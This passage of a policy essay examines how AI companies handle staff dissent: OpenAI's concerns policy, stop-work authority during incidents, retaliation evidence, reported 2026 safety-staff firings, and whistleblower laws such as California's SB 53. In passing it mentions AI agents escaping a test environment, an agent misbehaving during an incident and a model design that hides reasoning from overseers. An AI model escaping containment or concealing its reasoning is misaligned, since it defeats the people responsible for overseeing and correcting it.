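OpenAI has published the most detailed policy for staff who disagree. Its Raising Concerns Policy, dated January 12 (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, which could include paid outside testers. It treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Staff should normally raise safety concerns with the people they work with, but they can go to the Compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line" at any time. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of the policy that it had opened the line in April 2024.

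Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts and can send them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It aims to find out whether "the right decision makers" have made or are making the decision "based on sufficient information". This is a good way to catch objections that never reached those decision makers. If staff had used the channel to report the message board they saw in May 2026, Compliance might have discovered that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about it.

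The policy offers much less to someone once executives have overruled their objection. The two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's top executives about weak monitoring got an answer from people who apparently had the power to decide. Compliance could have closed the case after concluding that the right people knew enough. It could instead have sent the complaint to the board's committee, but the policy doesn't say when it must do so.

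The policy also gives no deadline for answering a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, but it promises someone who raises a safety concern only that it will tell them when the review is over. The policy describes no appeal and no pause during the review.

The Safety Advisory Group also has only an advisory role under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for catastrophic risks. The group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had worked on testing models for these risks. The framework can still work if other people run the tests and send the results to the same group. But an employee with a worrying result loses an obvious place to take it, and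 outsiders can't easily check whether the new arrangement is as clear as the old one.

Anthropic's equivalent policy, as it stood in 2025, designated an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee it. Staff could report possible violations to this officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. The reporting channel was for violations of the policy, so someone who thought the company was correctly following a bad policy would have had to argue the case through ordinary discussion.

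Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes councils that review dangerous test results, but no separate route for an employee who disagrees with a council. Employees can use Google's general channels for reporting misconduct, but these suit technical disagreements poorly because people can disagree without anyone having broken a rule.

Outside ratings of these arrangements are low. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found in its mid-2025 AI Safety Index that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median of 20 percent for risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and the ability to challenge decisions. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for pausing development,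 and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

These scores measure companies' written policies, not their behavior. A company might listen well without a policy, or ignore a good one. But in a dispute, an employee can hold her manager to a written rule more easily than to a good reputation. The scores are from 2025 and predate both OpenAI's current policy and the changes it made after the Hugging Face break-in.

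Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. They cite earlier research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. A bad result would not delay anything in the most modest version of the proposal, but more ambitious versions would require the company to postpone certain actions until it followed its policy in key areas. Although a yearly review would be far too slow to help during an incident, reviewers could find out whether anyone had used their stop authority that year and what happened to them.

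### Which designs help with which failures

| Design | Withheld objection | Softened objection | Undelivered objection | Overruled objection | Does the activity wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | A manager can file for someone who wants to stay unnamed | The form asks for consequences and an alternative | A senior manager must answer | Independent panel, then appeal | Not automatically |
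| NASA formal dissent and technical authority | Little help, since the dissenter has to speak openly | A formal dissent is hard to mistake for a comment | Goes to the next level of management | Appeal as high as the administrator | Usually, if the flight has not begun |
| Offshore stop-work authority | Little help to someone afraid to use it | "Stop" is clear | The worker does not need to reach a manager first | The worker can stop the job, but someone else can restart it | Yes |
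| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Anonymous reports | Reviewers can ask what the person means | Compliance can pass it on | May go to the board's committee, but need not | No stated rule |

None of these designs helps much when someone is too unsure to raise an objection. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts helps more, because it works even if no one speaks up. Stop authority covers dangers that don't trigger an alert, so a company running capable agents has good reason to want both.

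### The case against easy stopping

A company that lets anyone stop anything will have many needless stops. Suppose each of six people on a call has stop authority, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking that a safe system must stop. The chance that at least one of them stops it is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26.

If 50 people have the authority, the chance is 92 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most extreme judgment decides for everyone. People on the same call usually see the same evidence, so their mistakes overlap. The real figures would therefore be lower, but would still rise with each person added.

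How much this matters depends mainly on how long a stop lasts. At the earlier price of $200,000 for a five-hour pause, a 15-minute stop costs $10,000. With six people, needless stops would then cost about $2,600 per call on average. The authority pays for itself if even one call in 7,500 has a stop that the commander would not have ordered and that prevents a $20 million loss. If every stop lasts until morning, this has to happen on about one call in 380. A company worried about false alarms should therefore shorten the review before it takes away the right to stop.

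A company can also limit who has the authority to stop. The six people on the incident call need that authority more than the rest of the company does. An engineer who is not on the call could have the right to reach the incident commander immediately, while only people who know the system could stop it.

Managers may object that stop authority gives the researcher a veto without responsibility. She has no sales target, and the product manager has to answer to customers if she stops the agent, so she might stop it too easily. But the commander may be too willing to let the agent run, because other companies may bear most of the damage. Giving the researcher a temporary veto partly offsets this. In return, the company can ask her to explain what she fears, say what would let the agent restart, and help with the check. It should not punish her for a mistaken stop made in good faith, because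 fear of punishment would keep her from using the veto.

Some people might use a stop to win an argument they have already lost. If the researcher has stopped the agent once and a check found no passwords in the folder, she should need new evidence to stop it again for the same reason. The NRC similarly refuses to reconsider an issue it has already addressed unless someone brings significant new information. This requirement should apply only after a real check. If the commander merely repeated her first opinion and restarted the agent, the issue is still unresolved.

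Stopping an agent can also be the more dangerous choice, such as when a hospital relies on it to route emergency calls. Such a system needs a safe fallback prepared in advance, perhaps an older version or a human switchboard. Without one, the authority to stop the system should belong to someone who knows what depends on it. If a company discovers before an incident that it can't name any safe way to turn off an agent, it still has time to build one.

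A sensible rule would let the researcher on the 2:10 a.m. call pause the agent for 15 minutes without anyone's permission. She and the on-call engineer would use the time to look in the shared folder. Before the agent could be restarted, a named person other than the commander would have to read what they found and write down why restarting was safe. If the researcher still disagreed, her objection would go to a reviewer who had not been on the call and who had to answer within a few days. The reviewer could not undo any harm done that night, but could change what the next commander is allowed to do.

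## Retaliation, confidentiality and legal protection

The researcher may have a written right to pause the agent but not use it if a colleague lost his job after the last needless pause. *Retaliation* is punishment for speaking up, from a bad performance review to dismissal. It directly harms one person, but everyone who hears about it has to guess whether the same could happen to them.

### What observers learn

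Employees may overestimate their risk of retaliation because they are more likely to hear about famous cases, where retaliation is common, than about ordinary ones. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed one, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Retaliation was much less common in a broader 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew they had, about a third said they had faced threats or reprisals.

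Driving out objectors can also make a group quieter without frightening anyone who stays. In a laboratory experiment published in 2013, Ernesto Reuben and Matthew Stephenson let people report group members who lied for money. When membership was fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported someone, even if nobody in the group was lying. Some groups ended up with many liars and nobody who would report them.

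Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found evidence outside the laboratory that employees complain more when losing their jobs would cost them less. When states raised unemployment benefits, employees filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces with the federal safety agency. Unemployment benefits would hardly influence a well-paid AI researcher, but a lawsuit she could win or a quick offer from another company might.

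There is less direct evidence about people who watch a colleague suffer for speaking up. Several of the employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had learned to keep quiet this way, but many studies only ask people what they would do in an imagined case. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples in 2005 and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted people's intentions to report better than their actual reports. In the 2010 government survey, staff said that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more than unpleasant consequences for themselves, and ending retaliation would not address that concern.

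### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticize the company. The promise had no end date, and signers could not reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that the New York Times valued at about $1.7 million.

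OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. If OpenAI had never used the power, as Altman said, the threat alone had been enough to keep people quiet.

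On June 4, 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that 13 people signed it, seven of them by name. Most had worked at OpenAI and the others at Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter, which asked companies for four commitments:

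- They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity in response to it.
- They would create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization.
- They would let staff discuss risks publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not punish staff who, after other processes had failed, published confidential information about risks.

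The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signers.

OpenAI had met part of the first demand before the letter appeared. In its reply, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and mentioned its anonymous integrity hotline and new safety committee. Both are internal, so neither provided the requested way to reach regulators and outside experts. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements, alleging that they discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The same month, the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* asked the company to describe its non-retaliation policies and identify who received reports from its whistleblower channels.

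The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the internal process has failed. An earlier dismissal shows how such disputes arise. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* also reports his claim that human resources officially warned him for sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. When someone both raises concerns and shares documents, the company has two possible reasons to fire him, and colleagues cannot tell which one mattered.

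### The October 2026 firings

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that reviewed it. Wang was a program manager.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the inquiry began after a September news article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected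 them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages.

In a four-page letter published on October 8, the three denied leaking to the press and said that talk inside and outside OpenAI about the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak." They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the three, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

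The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department never removed it after she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

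In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said of the fired researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the break-in.

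OpenAI has not published its investigation or said which information it believes the three mishandled. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they could have shown whether the three shared secrets. Many people use the feature for ordinary privacy, so turning it on is weak evidence of a leak. But a company can reasonably worry when staff with access to its designs discuss their work with outsiders in messages that nobody can check later.

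*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on October 29, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions for OpenAI to answer by November 13. They asked what the three people it had fired had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI could not be compelled to answer, because the letter came from individual members of Congress.

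A dismissal with an undisclosed reason can silence even people who mostly believe the company. In the earlier example, the researcher speaks if she thinks the others have a 30 percent chance of listening, because her expected benefit is 3 and her expected cost only 1.8. Now suppose that losing her job would cost her 50. She will stay silent if she thinks that objecting carries more than this chance of dismissal:

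(3 − 1.8) / 50 = 2.4%.

She has just heard that three colleagues lost their jobs. If the company punishes objectors, she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance she will be next. She stays silent if she thinks it more than 24 percent likely that the three lost their jobs for objecting, so she could be 70 percent sure the company is telling the truth and still say nothing.

The firings may discourage dissent on incident calls less than this example suggests. OpenAI's accusation concerned information that reached outsiders, and staff can distinguish that from objecting to a plan in front of the commander. The firings seem more likely to discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators, even when doing so is part of their job. If Korbak's account is right, even an employee authorized to talk to evaluators cannot be sure which conversations are safe. Clear written rules about what staff may tell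 METR would help, whichever side is right about what happened in October.

### Asking staff whether they are afraid

The letter's claim that colleagues are afraid is plausible, but the three had already left when they made it, and frightened people rarely say so publicly. An independent survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, could test the claim. AIWI is inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say anonymously what keeps people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI promises a report, but its invitation includes no results, so there is still no good estimate of how common fear is among these companies' staff.

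The report may not settle the argument about OpenAI, because respondents need not name their employer and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. Measuring whether the October firings made people more afraid would require answers from the same company before and after the firings. OpenAI might have such data if it already runs regular staff surveys, but employees who have just heard about phone checks may not trust an anonymous survey from their employer.

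### Resignations and anonymous warnings

Some people object publicly only once they have decided to leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes the resignation of David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that failures become more serious as AI grows more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the lack of care on the sprint "from one launch to the next".

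OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures strengthen safeguards, but Robinson's complaint was mainly about speed. OpenAI had just shelved a model that failed its alignment tests, which is better evidence that it is willing to slow down than anything in the reply.

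A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning about the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. So at least some Anthropic staff were willing to criticize the company under their own names while still working there.

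A resignation can put pressure on executives, but it removes the objector from every later incident call. The warning the public hears is general and rarely includes the technical details needed to check a particular decision. An employee who resigns to protest the AI race may still be barred from revealing the test result that convinced her.

Employees who speak to the press anonymously can stay in their jobs. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow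 down or hold back.

These employees evidently had objections and told a reporter about them. Readers cannot tell whether the employees had told their managers first, or how many people "many" means. Executives who learn from a news story that their staff are afraid also cannot ask anyone which models and tests the story refers to. Anonymity works better in an internal channel that lets an investigator ask questions without learning the employee's name.

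### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A model's weights can be copied, and the developer cannot get them back once another company or a foreign government has them. Details of a training method can save a rival months of expensive experiments. Threats can also come from inside the company. Free Press Journal reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested and accused of bugging a room used for sensitive meetings. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

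Secrecy sometimes makes AI safer. If Astra's design makes a model's reasoning harder to see, publishing enough detail for others to copy it could spread the problem to every company that wants the same performance gain. A description of how agents escaped a test environment could help someone attack a similar one. Staff also say less on incident calls if they expect a colleague to pass their words to a reporter.

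These arguments justify limits on sharing weights, designs and unfixed vulnerabilities, but not non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticize the company even when they use only public information. The arguments also do not require a company to stop staff from giving secrets to a regulator. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

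The difficult cases are those like Balesni's, in which an employee removes what he considers sensitive and shares the rest with an expert the government has not appointed. If every employee can decide what is safe to share, some will make mistakes, which the company cannot undo, but a company with sole control over the decision can classify embarrassing facts as sensitive. An agreed reviewer could settle individual cases quickly, but would need enough independence from both sides for staff to trust the answer.

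### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of the people who might object during an AI incident. As signed, its whistleblower rules apply to *covered employees*, defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a product manager or an ordinary on-call engineer may not. The definition does not mention contractors.

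A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's safety rules, for example by failing to report an incident. She needs only reasonable cause to believe either claim, so the law protects her if she makes an honest mistake.

The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list reporters or independent researchers. OpenAI's three former employees have not said they shared evidence of a catastrophic danger with an outside safety group, but if they had, this part of the law would not have protected that disclosure. It could protect them if they showed that OpenAI had fired them for reporting such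 a danger internally.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not share the report or the response with that person.

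The law shifts the burden of proof in lawsuits. An employee first has to show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company then has to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees when a company has mixed motives, but the company could still meet its burden if it has well-documented evidence that the employee violated its information rules.

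These rules give the researcher on the 2:10 a.m. call little protection. She fears a loss of about $20 million, but SB 53's threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion. She also thinks the danger is only 10 percent likely, so a court might doubt that she has reasonable cause to believe it is "specific and substantial." If the commander tells her to stop wasting everyone's time and her manager later marks her down for speaking up, she probably has no claim under the law.

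She would have a stronger case if the agent later caused a reportable incident and the company hid it. She could then tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully fire her for doing so.

New York's general whistleblower law comes closer to covering her original doubt. It protects employees who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. But stolen passwords may endanger only customers' money, and the law has no provision for an employee who loses an argument over how to contain the breach.

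### European and federal protection

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It protects reports of reasonable suspicions and of breaches that are very likely to happen. People may report internally or go straight to an authority. They may go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

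Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. If a worker suffers after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Contracts cannot waive these rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further than the directive because it addresses reports about systemic risks, which need not involve a breach. It lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a company does not retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about such risks.

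If the researcher worked in Paris, the directive would protect her for reporting that her company had concealed a serious incident, but would not clearly protect her for disputing a lawful plan. Leaving a misbehaving agent running could breach a provider's duty to reduce serious risks, but she would need reasonable grounds to think so, and few engineers can make that judgment in ten minutes. The directive is less certain to protect an engineer employed in California, because she would have to rely on the national laws that implement it in Europe.

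No federal law protects AI staff specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if it had not reached a decision after 180 days. Those who won could get their jobs back with double back pay.

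The last of the three categories would suit the researcher best, since it concerns a failure to respond to danger. It would also protect reports to a supervisor. But she would still have to persuade somebody afterward that passwords in a shared folder were a substantial danger to the public, even though she had put the chance at one in ten.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Does it cover the researcher's doubt on the call? |
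|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | Probably not. The feared loss is far below the threshold |
| EU whistleblower directive, through the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and applicants | Actual or likely breaches of the act | Only if the plan might break the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of law, security lapses that could allow theft, or failure to respond to a substantial danger | Possibly, if the danger reaches the public |

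### What the law leaves to companies

The law can influence what an engineer says on an incident call only if she already believes it would protect her, because a lawsuit starts after the decision and the punishment and may take years. If she is sure that a court would give her job back, she might speak more readily, much as workers complained more when losing a job became less costly. But she has to know the law exists, so SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights.

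In a 2016 study of reporting hotlines at audit firms, James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault found that notices spelling out protections against particular kinds of retaliation made people less willing to report, apparently because the list reminded them of what could happen. The participants responded to a hypothetical case, so companies should test the wording of such notices before dropping them.

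Lawmakers have a reason not to protect every technical disagreement. If they did, a company might have to defend itself in court whenever it demoted an engineer who had often been wrong, and judges would have to decide whether a server block was a reasonable way to contain an agent. Laws that protect reports of danger or illegality avoid most of these disputes, but they leave out the objections that incident teams hear most often, which concern uncertain problems and lawful plans.

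A company can protect those objections itself. It could promise in employment contracts not to count a good-faith objection during an incident against anyone in a performance review, even if the objection is wrong. It could also require a board committee to review any dismissal of someone who had recently raised a safety concern, before the dismissal takes effect. The committee could read the confidential evidence and tell staff whether it supported the stated reason, without revealing the evidence. If the committee persuaded the researcher that there was only a 10 percent chance her colleagues had lost their jobs for objecting, she would put her own risk of dismissal at 1 percent and again have more to gain from speaking than from staying silent.
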